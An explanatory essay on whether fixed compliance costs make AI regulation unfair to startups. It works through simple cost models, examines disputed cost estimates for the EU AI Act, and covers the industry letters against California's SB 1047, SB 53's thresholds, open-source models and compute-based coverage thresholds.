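# Fixed compliance costs and small firms as an argument against AI regulation

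## Why the same rule can cost a small firm more

Complying with a regulation often costs a small firm about as much as it costs a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small firm's revenue. Critics of AI regulation conclude that such rules are bad because they keep startups out of the market and protect the large companies already in it.

Startups, open-source advocates and venture investors have used this argument against the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The argument is much older than AI regulation. In the United States, the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to consider how new rules would affect small firms, and economists and legal scholars had worked out much of the theory by the early 2000s. More recently, *Data Governance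 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on studies of the EU's data protection law and describes uniform compliance duties as regressive, meaning that they burden smaller firms proportionally more than larger ones.

### The cost model

Let R be a firm's annual revenue. Its annual compliance cost, C, has two parts:

C = F + vR

F is the fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the firm's output. The second part does grow, and v is the amount the firm spends on compliance for each additional euro of revenue. Dividing by revenue gives the compliance burden:

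C/R = F/R + v

As revenue rises, F/R shrinks towards zero and the burden falls towards v. Under an invented rule with F = €300,000 a year and v = 1%, a firm with €2 million in revenue pays €320,000, or 16% of revenue. A firm with €200 million in revenue pays €2.3 million, which is about seven times as much but only 1.15% of revenue.

The legal scholar Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), gives the example of a rule that makes employers file certain information on every new hire. Collecting the information might take half an hour per person, which is a variable cost. But the employer must also find out what the rule requires, design a form, train staff to use it and check that they do. These are fixed costs, because they are roughly the same for five hires as for five hundred. For an AI company, fixed costs would include legal advice and the quality management system, the written procedures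 and controls that the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems (AI used in listed sensitive fields or regulated products).

The model's simplifications can make a small firm's costs look too low or too high. A large firm can employ a full-time compliance specialist, while a small firm's owner may do the work, and do it slowly, so v may also be higher for the small firm. But small firms can buy compliance from a contractor that spreads the development cost over many clients. Bradford cites standardised pension plans, which cost small American employers less than individually designed ones. Using a contractor lowers F but doesn't eliminate it, since the contractor may charge about the same for a client with 50 employees as for one with 100.

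### The smallest viable firm

Suppose that a firm earns a profit margin of m before compliance. After compliance its profit is mR − F − vR, which reaches zero at

R* = F/(m − v)

With the invented figures and a margin of 20%, the smallest viable firm has revenue, R*, of about €1.6 million. At a margin of 5%, it needs €7.5 million. Doubling the fixed compliance cost, F, doubles R*. If the margin, m, is no higher than the compliance cost per euro of revenue, v, no firm of any size can comply and make money.

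Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, ran a similar calculation for two hypothetical AI companies, a startup with $2 million in revenue and a "tech giant" with $20 million. Both start with a fixed compliance cost of $200,000. When that cost triples, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the larger company's falls only from 22% to 20%. In the formula, R* rises from about $0.9 million to $2.6 million, which is more than the startup's revenue. Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports the same 13% and −7% as a finding by Harvard researchers. In Wu and Liu's calculation, at least, these figures come from assumed accounts and don't measure what any real startup pays.

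R* matters most when someone is deciding whether to start a firm. A founder who expects to stay below R* for years has a reason not to start, particularly if much of F falls due before the first sale. But venture-funded startups often plan to lose money for years. For them, F adds to the capital they must raise. An F of €300,000 is a serious obstacle to a company raising €1 million but a minor one to a company raising €50 million.

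The effect of a higher fixed cost on a whole industry changes over time. *Measuring the Impact of Regulation on Small Firms* (Dole, 2001), a working paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, traces this effect through a standard model of a competitive market. At first prices don't change, because firms set their output by the cost of producing one more unit. Owners pay the whole amount out of profit. In the long run some firms leave, supply shrinks and the price rises until it covers the new cost. The market ends up with fewer firms, each producing more. If demand is growing, the number of firms may never fall, and the rule may just slow the arrival of new ones.

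The effect is small in Dole's own example, a proposed EPA rule on hazardous emissions from boat building. On Dole's illustrative figures, the rule would have added $11 to the cost of a $22,379 sailboat and about $5,100 a year to each firm's fixed costs. That fixed cost is regressive, but for the smallest builder in the analysis, with $6.7 million in revenue, it came to less than 0.1% of revenue. Dole estimated that the equilibrium number of firms would fall by 0.23% to 0.58%, which an industry growing at 11% a year would make up in one to three weeks.

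Where the fixed cost F is large, incumbents may gain from the rule. They also pay F, but if the rule drives out enough competitors, they can gain more from the resulting higher prices than they spend on compliance. Bradford found the evidence on this mixed. More recently, Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, found that rising regulatory costs in the United States were associated with lower sales and profitability at small firms and higher sales and profitability at large ones.

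### Costs per product and per jurisdiction

So far F has been a cost that each firm pays once. But many compliance costs, such as testing a system and writing its technical documentation, recur with every product, and these give large firms much less of an advantage from size alone. Suppose the €300,000 is a cost per product. A company with a hundred products, each bringing in €2 million, pays €30 million, or 15% of its €200 million revenue. A startup with one such product pays the same share. The advantage goes to companies with large revenue per product, which big technology companies often, but not always, have.

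Other costs recur in each place a firm does business. Wu and Liu, executives of the autonomous-driving startup PerceptIn, report that compliance cost the company $344,000 per deployment on average, against about $150,000 for research and development. For a pilot in one European city, PerceptIn budgeted 20 working days for dealing with the regulator and needed 400. This is one company's account of its own costs, in an industry that puts vehicles among the public. Much of the expense also came from a lack of settled rules, so a clear rule might have lowered F. In China, for example, PerceptIn had to devise its own testing plan because no relevant standard existed.

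Several overlapping legal regimes multiply F. Say that a firm must satisfy n regimes, that each would cost F on its own, and that a share s of the work done for one regime can be reused in the next. The first regime costs F and each further one costs (1 − s)F, so the total is

F[1 + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

For twelve regimes, with the invented figures and a 20% margin, the results are as follows.

| Share of work reusable (s) | Total fixed compliance cost | Smallest viable revenue |
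|---|---|---|
| 0% | €3.6 million | €18.9 million |
| 50% | €1.95 million | €10.3 million |
| 80% | €0.96 million | €5.1 million |
| 100% | €0.3 million | €1.6 million |

Twelve is a plausible value for n. The startup advocacy group Engine warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen American states can face a dozen different sets of obligations. That warning does not specify s, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

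There is reason to think s is well above zero. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of AI requirements in Canada, identified 23 that overlap across jurisdictions, including incident response and documentation of how a system works. One control can satisfy several governments if the firm's paperwork follows each one's terminology and format. But s is unlikely to reach 100%. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which maps the EU AI Act against two voluntary frameworks, concludes that firms can reuse effort and evidence across them, but that certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish legal conformity with the Act. Neither paper measures s as a share of cost, which is what the formula needs.

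The table also assumes that the firm must enter all twelve markets. Usually it can choose, and another market is worth entering if revenue there exceeds (1 − s)F/(m − v), which is about €316,000 at s = 80%. A small firm may therefore survive rules that differ between markets by staying out of some of them, but it would grow more slowly and customers in those markets would have fewer choices.

### When lighter rules for small firms make sense

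An obvious response is a carve-out, which exempts small firms from a rule or gives them a lighter version of it. Economists call the graduated form "tiering". Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that where there are economies of scale in compliance, a tiered rule can sometimes leave some people better off than a uniform rule would, and nobody worse off. In their simplified model, the regulator taxes harmful output and, as Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, can observe each firm's type.

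Bradford's version needs only the cost model and one more term. Suppose that the rule prevents harm worth b for each euro of the firm's revenue, with b greater than v. Applying the rule to a firm then costs more than it saves whenever F + vR > bR, which is to say whenever

R < F/(b − v)

If b is 5%, the line falls at €7.5 million. Exempting firms below it raises welfare, even though the rule does more good than harm overall. Bradford argues that such a line exists no matter how harm varies with firm size. The law professor Richard Pierce had objected that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation aims to prevent. Bradford answers that a tiny enough firm can do almost no harm but would still pay F in full.

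This answer assumes that the harm a firm can do shrinks to zero as the firm gets smaller. That is true for minimum wages, where the harm depends on how many workers the firm employs. It is much less clear for a ten-person company that releases a dangerous AI model. Let H be the expected harm that the rule prevents at any firm, however small. The size below which firms should be exempt then becomes (F − H)/(b − v), and once H is as large as F, no firm is small enough to exempt. If compliance cut the yearly chance of a €10 billion accident by one in 10,000, H would be €1 million, more than three times the F in the example.

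Much therefore depends on how lawmakers measure size. Bradford recommends using a measure that rises with the benefits of the rule, such as the quantity of pollutants a factory discharges. Revenue may be a poor measure of how dangerous an AI model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI-specific thresholds have mostly relied on the computation used in training, while SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

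Kaplow adds that small firms are a particular concern because they often cannot pay for the damage they cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers have this problem.

Carve-outs create work for regulators, who must police the boundary, and for firms, which must find out which side of it they are on. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) argues that relief that ends too quickly also gives firms a reason to stay small. With the invented figures and an exemption up to €7.5 million, a firm that crosses the line immediately owes €375,000 a year and must grow to about €9.5 million before its profit returns to its previous level.

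Kaplow shows that a more expensive rule does not necessarily mean lawmakers should exempt more firms. A firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking to escape the rule would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking as it would lose in profit. Everyone else is affected by the change in harm. Once exempt, the firm would do more harm per unit of output but produce less, so total harm could rise or fall.

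### Three separate claims

The argument as critics usually make it runs together a claim about burden, a claim about entry and a claim about welfare.

The burden is regressive whenever the fixed cost F is above zero and firms of all sizes face the same duties. How regressive it is is hard to measure. Bradford notes that many studies compare large firms under a full rule with small firms under a weaker version.

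A rule can be regressive without keeping firms out of the market. The sailboat rule was regressive but would have deterred almost nobody. Showing that an AI rule deters entry requires knowing how large F is relative to the revenue, margins and funding of potential entrants, and ideally how many firms entered before and after the rule took effect.

Even solid evidence that the rule deters firms from entering the market would not show that it does society net harm. If b in Bradford's model were 50%, the exemption line would fall to about €0.6 million, and firms between there and €1.6 million would close. Bradford would still apply the rule to them, because the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of complying. Judging a rule this way requires estimating the harm it prevents and comparing that with its full costs, including lost competition and products that are never built. We can't estimate the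 harm prevented from how the burden varies with firm size. A rule whose costs rose in proportion to revenue would not be regressive, but its costs could still exceed its benefits.

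## The case made by startups, open-source advocates and investors

Most people who make this argument are more concerned with whether new companies can enter the market than with the burden itself. They say a new company must pay for lawyers, documentation and audits before it has sold anything, while its established rivals already employ people who do this work. In a letter to the legislator who introduced SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) warned that the bill's paperwork would raise startups' costs, "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". In Fortune, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt write that state legislators who wanted to constrain large technology companies have "built a moat around incumbents".

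The full case includes problems that the cost model leaves out. A startup may pay more than a large firm for the same hour of compliance work, and may be unable to predict how many hours it will need. An open-source project may have no revenue to pay for compliance at all. A startup that isn't covered by a rule can still suffer if the rule discourages other companies from releasing the models the startup builds on.

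### The €400,000 product

The best-known figure in the European debate is a compliance cost of €400,000 for a single high-risk product. It comes from *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation published three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Mueller estimated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits, which implies a profit margin of 10%. The Center is part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to check who sits on such think tanks' boards before trusting their reports.

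Mueller drew on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission funded and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led. For this part, the study relied heavily on one health-software expert at Philips, who knew what similar assessments of medical devices cost. Its example is a firm with 100 employees that brings one product to market.

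| Cost | Firm with no quality management system | Firm that already has one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Staff training and general documentation | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Documentation and outside review of the product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
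| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Upkeep each year | €71,400 | €71,400 |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to Mueller's use of these numbers. It put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, and suggested that Mueller had simply added the two. But Renda and colleagues print the sum themselves, as €264,400 to €401,450. The actual mistake in Mueller's report for the Center was to apply this figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, for which Renda and colleagues give €216,000 to €319,000. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, add that the Center overlooked the difference between the Renda study and the Commission's own impact assessment, which leaves out some of the costs.

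The 40% figure is also misleading because it compares a mostly one-off cost with a single year's profit. With the corrected upper figure, a firm earning €1 million would lose 32% of its profit in the first year and about 7% in each later year.

CEPS also pointed out that only a firm without a quality management system would pay the full amount. An EU official told Tech Monitor that such a firm would be a "truly exceptional case" and that other firms would have no additional costs. The study contradicts the second claim, since a firm with a system would still pay at least €117,750. Mueller replied that the official's assumption only showed how the Act would favour incumbents. This is the best point in the exchange, because a startup building its first product is the firm most likely to lack a system. Renda and colleagues had themselves warned that the upfront cost might keep SMEs out of the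 market, and some of the companies they interviewed said they might avoid regulated products.

Renda and colleagues also estimate roughly how the cost changes with firm size. They assume that about half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed, that the other half grows with the number of staff, and that the yearly upkeep is entirely fixed. Extending their formula to a firm with ten employees gives €177,000 to €252,000, or at least €17,700 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 per employee for the firm with 100. Even on CEPS's figures, then, the burden is much heavier for smaller firms relative to their size, but this result comes from the assumed split and not from any small firm's accounts.

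Mueller's estimate that compliance would cost the EU economy €31 billion in total is much weaker. CEPS replied that Mueller had applied a compliance cost of 17% to all investment in AI, although the study expected only about 10% of AI systems to count as high-risk. The 17% is also the cost for a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

### Newer European estimates

For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations with 5 to 4,000 employees. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time, which is a great deal for a startup with fewer than 20 people. A medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected to pay €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

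The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, produced the study with the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Kilian sits on the association's board and also runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing. The association's members would have to pay for compliance, while CertifAI could gain customers from it, so these interests partly conflict. A bigger problem is that the companies were guessing, because the technical standards specifying what they had to do were not yet final.

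Later publications present these guesses as firmer numbers. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the study, gives about €200,000 a year as the starting point for SMEs, without mentioning the estimate of €100,000 plus founders' time. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Bonefeld-Dahl heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE and cites the same two studies. The lower figure, €320,000, is the CEPS study's upper estimate for a firm of that size. The €600,000 appears to be the sum of €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000 from different companies' answers, some of which were yearly costs. The claim that compliance could take 40% of profits also reappears.

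Bonefeld-Dahl's anecdotes are more useful for the claim about entry. One manufacturer had developed an AI camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers and shutting down production at night. The company abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't name the company or give its size, so the example shows that the Act can deter a product but not that it deters small firms in particular.

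The German AI Association (2026) broadly welcomes the Commission's plan to amend the Act but still speaks of "disproportionate burdens" on startups and SMEs. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so all of the figures above are forecasts.

### The letters against SB 1047

SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, had argued that this protected startups. The venture capital firm a16z, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, disputed that claim in its letter of 2 August 2024.

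Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million, and concluded that even early-stage startups routinely spend that much on training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to the total a company raises. A startup that can spend $100 million on a single model also has substantial funds, however few people it employs. A hypothetical $2 million compliance bill would add 2% to the cost of that model.

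The objection about modified models would matter more to a company with little money. Many startups take a model that somebody else has built and train it further for their own purpose, which is called fine-tuning. According to a16z, the bill covered fine-tuning whatever the training cost, and set no threshold for other "covered model derivatives". On that reading, anyone who changed a covered model would have to comply, and the fixed-cost argument would apply fully because changing a model can be cheap. However, the passage a16z cites only defines a derivative and doesn't establish who must comply for one. Later that month, legislators added a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

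a16z also expected the bill to catch more companies each year. The computing power that goes into training AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and a16z predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. As evidence it counted three models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, where 16 months earlier there had been none. But this was the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, and the three were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4, which their developers had trained from scratch. Cheaper computing would also have moved models below the $100 million line. a16z was on firmer ground in objecting that a new state agency could change the definition of a covered model from 2027, with no clear limits on how it used that power.

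The letter's passage about lawyers comes closest to the fixed-cost argument. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year, hire an outside auditor and certify the risks of their models under penalty of perjury. a16z wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for this, while startups must pay expensive outside counsel and already spend most of their money on computing. The letter doesn't estimate the cost, so it is unclear whether the fixed cost would have been large compared with a training bill of $100 million. But the penalties would have been proportional to the model's computing cost, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

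Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young startups, sent its own letter in June 2024, signed by more than 100 founders. It objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised the same objection in August and added that the bill would harm university researchers, who depend on open models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, World Labs.

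The letter from Engine (2024) relies less on the possibility that startups would cross the threshold. Startups use other companies' models, and they benefit when developers compete on price and quality. SB 1047 would have made developers certify that a model was safe before training it, with steep penalties attached to that judgement. Engine called such certification guesswork at best. Developers might then have built fewer models, or built them outside California. This argument applies even if the law exempts every startup. But it depends on how the largest developers would react to liability, not on the fixed costs, which they can easily afford.

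### Open-source models

The developer of an open-source model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Such a project may have no revenue from which to pay the fixed compliance cost, F. A firm in the cost model can grow until its sales cover F, but a volunteer project or university lab that gives its model away earns no more as its users increase. The project therefore stops unless someone donates the money.

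Open-source developers also can't recall copies of a model once they publish it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Before a developer began training a covered model, SB 1047 would have required it to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Wiener said that this duty applied only to models within the developer's control, but a16z read the text as making that exception only for derivatives. Y Combinator feared that the requirement would amount to a ban on open-source AI, and Li expected programmers to hesitate before building on a model that somebody might later shut down.

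These two problems mostly affect different developers. A project without revenue rarely has $100 million to spend on training, so SB 1047 would not have affected most such projects unless a16z was right about derivatives. Large companies such as Meta were the most likely to face the shutdown duty, and the greater risk for small firms was that those companies would stop publishing their models. Engine points out that open models let startups skip the expensive parts of development and concentrate on their own products.

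The EU AI Act creates a different difficulty for companies that build on open-source models. A company that puts a general-purpose AI model to a high-risk use can become subject to the duties of a provider, and Kilian and colleagues note that it might pass some of them back to the model's developer. A commercial developer can accept those duties in a contract and charge for the work, but a volunteer project has little reason to accept them and may have nobody to do the work.

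### What an hour of compliance costs

So far F has been the same for every firm, but small firms may pay more for the same work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, illustrates this with California's official estimate for new privacy rules. One rule requires companies to assess the risks of how they process personal information. The state's economists expected this to take each business 120 hours in the first year. They assumed employees would do the work at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768 per business.

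Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that many small businesses would have to hire a specialist. At $148 an hour, a crowdsourced rate for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours cost $17,760, or 0.9% of revenue for a covered firm that brings in $2 million. A firm with $200 million in revenue that does the work in-house pays 0.003%. The small firm's share is about 260 times as large, because its revenue is 100 times smaller and its hourly rate is 2.6 times higher.

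The gap between the rates probably overstates the difference in cost. An hourly wage leaves out benefits and other employment costs, which a consultant's fee has to cover. A consultant who does many assessments should also work faster, and one who needed only 46 hours would cost no more than the employee. Rinehart uses the official wages for the preferred estimate and treats every firm paying the consultant's rate as an extreme case.

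The number of hours may be a larger source of error than the rate. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with the official estimate of 120. This is weak evidence, but the official figure is also based on conversations with people in the industry rather than records of time spent.

### Differing state laws

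By 2026 the American complaint was more about the number of bills than about any single one. Richardson and Tanenblatt count more than 1,200 AI bills in the states in 2025, at least 145 of which became law. In their example of a hiring tool, California requires the maker to keep records for four years and test for bias, Colorado requires an impact assessment, and New York City requires an independent audit and its own form of notice. Each place also defines the basic terms differently, so the company has to analyse the same product several times.

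Investors and business groups say much the same. a16z warns in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that divergent laws in even a handful of states could make it hard to offer AI products across state lines. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants a federal framework to protect small businesses from "crushing compliance costs". Josh Schwartz, who runs the startup Phaselaw, said at a June 2026 discussion that it was nearly impossible to comply with every privacy law that might apply, according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech*. The American Innovators Network, which campaigns on behalf of startups, sponsored the event.

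The total number of laws overstates the problem for any one company. In the formula for overlapping regimes, n is the number of laws a particular product must satisfy, which is three in the hiring example, not 145. The complaint is also an argument for one rule instead of many. A company would still pay F under a single federal law, and a strict federal law could cost it more than several lenient state laws.

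### The PerceptIn evidence

Richardson and Tanenblatt open with PerceptIn, the autonomous-driving startup that Wu and Liu ran. They write that it budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations but had to pay more than $344,000 per deployment, and that it recently went out of business.

Wu and Liu give a different account. The $10,000 was the budget for a pilot in one European city, which actually cost $200,000. The $344,000 is an average across deployment projects, so it makes little sense to compare the two numbers. The European pilot still cost twenty times its budget, which supports the claim that startups can't predict these costs. But the regulatory problems that Wu and Liu describe arose in Europe, China and Japan, not the United States. In Japan, PerceptIn spent $500,000 on preparation, promotion and marketing to win the government's confidence, and Wu and Liu treat this as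 an indirect compliance cost. In China, it spent $25,000 a month on testing and demonstrations because the rules were unclear. Richardson and Tanenblatt nevertheless cite China as a country with coherent rules, and they offer no evidence that compliance costs caused PerceptIn's closure.

The simulation that they attribute to Harvard researchers appears in *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, a version of Wu and Liu's paper published in the Kennedy School Review, a student publication. The simulation's result follows from its assumptions. Each company keeps 23% of its revenue after paying for everything except the fixed compliance cost, so its operating margin is 23% minus that cost's share of revenue. The startup's fixed cost begins at 10% of revenue, so tripling it takes 20 percentage points off the margin. The drop would be very different if the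 cost began at another share of revenue.

| Fixed compliance cost as a share of revenue | Margin before the increase | Margin after F triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Wu and Liu's "tech giant") | 22% | 20% |
| 2% | 21% | 17% |
| 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 10% (their startup) | 13% | −7% |

Tripling the fixed cost causes the startup to make a loss only if that cost starts above 7.7% of revenue, or about $153,000. Wu and Liu don't say which rule would triple it. Their "tech giant" has $20 million in revenue and could qualify as an SME in the EU.

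PerceptIn is only one company, and Wu and Liu want standard rules for AI rather than no regulation. They propose a consumer protection agency for AI, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. They suggest that specialist companies handle compliance for many startups at once until governments agree on standard rules.

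## The replies: thresholds, exemptions and small cost shares

Supporters of AI regulation mostly accept that compliance has a fixed cost, but they dispute how much of it small firms have to bear. Lawmakers can exempt small firms. Supporters say that where a rule applies, complying costs very little compared with building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Larger companies can also take on some of the cost, or AI can reduce it by taking over compliance work.

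### Who the American laws leave out

The final version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and cost more than $10 million. Senator Wiener based his assurance to startups on these thresholds. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill's only provisions that applied below them were some whistleblower protections and rules for companies that rent out very large computing clusters.

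The $10 million threshold, added late, would have changed little at first. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023, so 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million, well above the new threshold. But a16z had worried that a state agency could redefine covered models from 2027. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could have changed the compute threshold for training but not the dollar threshold, which was indexed to inflation. The agency could not have changed the dollar threshold for fine-tuning either, so a startup spending $9 million on fine-tuning would have stayed exempt however far the agency lowered the compute thresholds.

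Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. In the exemption model, this means that H, the harm a rule prevents at even the smallest firm, may be large. Investors had also wanted a veto, but Newsom's reason was almost the opposite of theirs and would justify a law that covers more startups.

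A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold (*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

| Developer | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Has trained one, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers |
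| Has trained one, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, summarise risk assessments and run an anonymous reporting channel |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Most companies would publish these anyway, so the fixed cost for the middle group is probably low. SB 53 also avoids the problem with modified models that a16z saw in SB 1047. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model has no duties unless its own computing exceeds that level.

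Opponents of the bill won further concessions as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Covered developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE and SB 53 place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered computing power providers and auditors.

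These exemptions may not last. The findings in SB 53 say that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, treats which companies to cover as an open question. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office in November, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopted these recommendations without a threshold, startups would face the fixed costs that SB 53 spares them.

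### Relief in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its duties for high-risk systems to SMEs but makes some of those duties cheaper to meet. SMEs can use a simplified form for technical documentation, pay lower fees for outside assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Firms with fewer than ten employees can also simplify parts of their quality management system.

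SMEs also face lower maximum fines. For most violations, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. A startup with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €60,000 for such a violation.

The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would extend simplified documentation and the lower fines to small mid-caps. These companies are too big to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. The fixed-cost argument gives little support for helping the largest of them, since even the disputed €400,000 for a high-risk product is less than 0.3% of €150 million in turnover. The Omnibus as enacted in July 2026 also postponed the high-risk duties, which helps firms of every size. AI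 in regulated products gets the longest delay, to August 2028.

Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to prepare the EU AI Act's technical documentation, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It also doesn't reduce the duties of a startup that builds a high-risk product, such as recruitment software, on an open model.

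Modifying a model rarely brings the full duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few startups would use close to that much compute to modify a large model.

### Firms that stay below the line

An exemption gives firms a reason to stay small enough to keep it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied this in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. An unusually large number of firms there stop just short of 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their main estimate, the welfare loss was 3.4% of GDP, mostly through unemployment, because wages didn't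 fall enough to offset the cost.

SB 53 is unlikely to have a comparable effect at its threshold of $500 million in revenue. Suppose its heavier duties cost a company an extra $416,000 a year, a figure based on the highest estimate for a draft of the RAISE Act, discussed below. At a profit margin of 20%, about $2.1 million in extra revenue would cover that cost, and few companies would give up growth to avoid it. The EU's SME relief should also have a modest effect, because a firm that outgrows it was already paying much of the cost. The French result is a stronger warning against full exemptions from expensive rules.

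A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that plans a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 1% below the threshold, escapes SB 53 however large it grows in other respects.

### Compute as a measure of danger

Lawmakers chose training compute because it roughly predicts how capable a model is and how much money its developer has. O'Keefe and Frazier note that reasoning models, which do more of their computing when they answer a question, have weakened the link between training compute and capability. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute.

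The threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses some highly capable models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this includes the computing used after initial training. SB 53 also counts that computing, so models below 10²⁶ fall outside its definition of a frontier model. A developer can be covered because of one larger model and still have no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report for a smaller but highly capable one. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ may cover some of these models, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models individually.

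In 2024 a16z predicted that many startups would soon exceed the thresholds. Kaplan's figures are for only one company, but they suggest a different problem, since some of the world's best models now fall below the thresholds. A startup that benefits from the same efficiency improvements can also stay below them.

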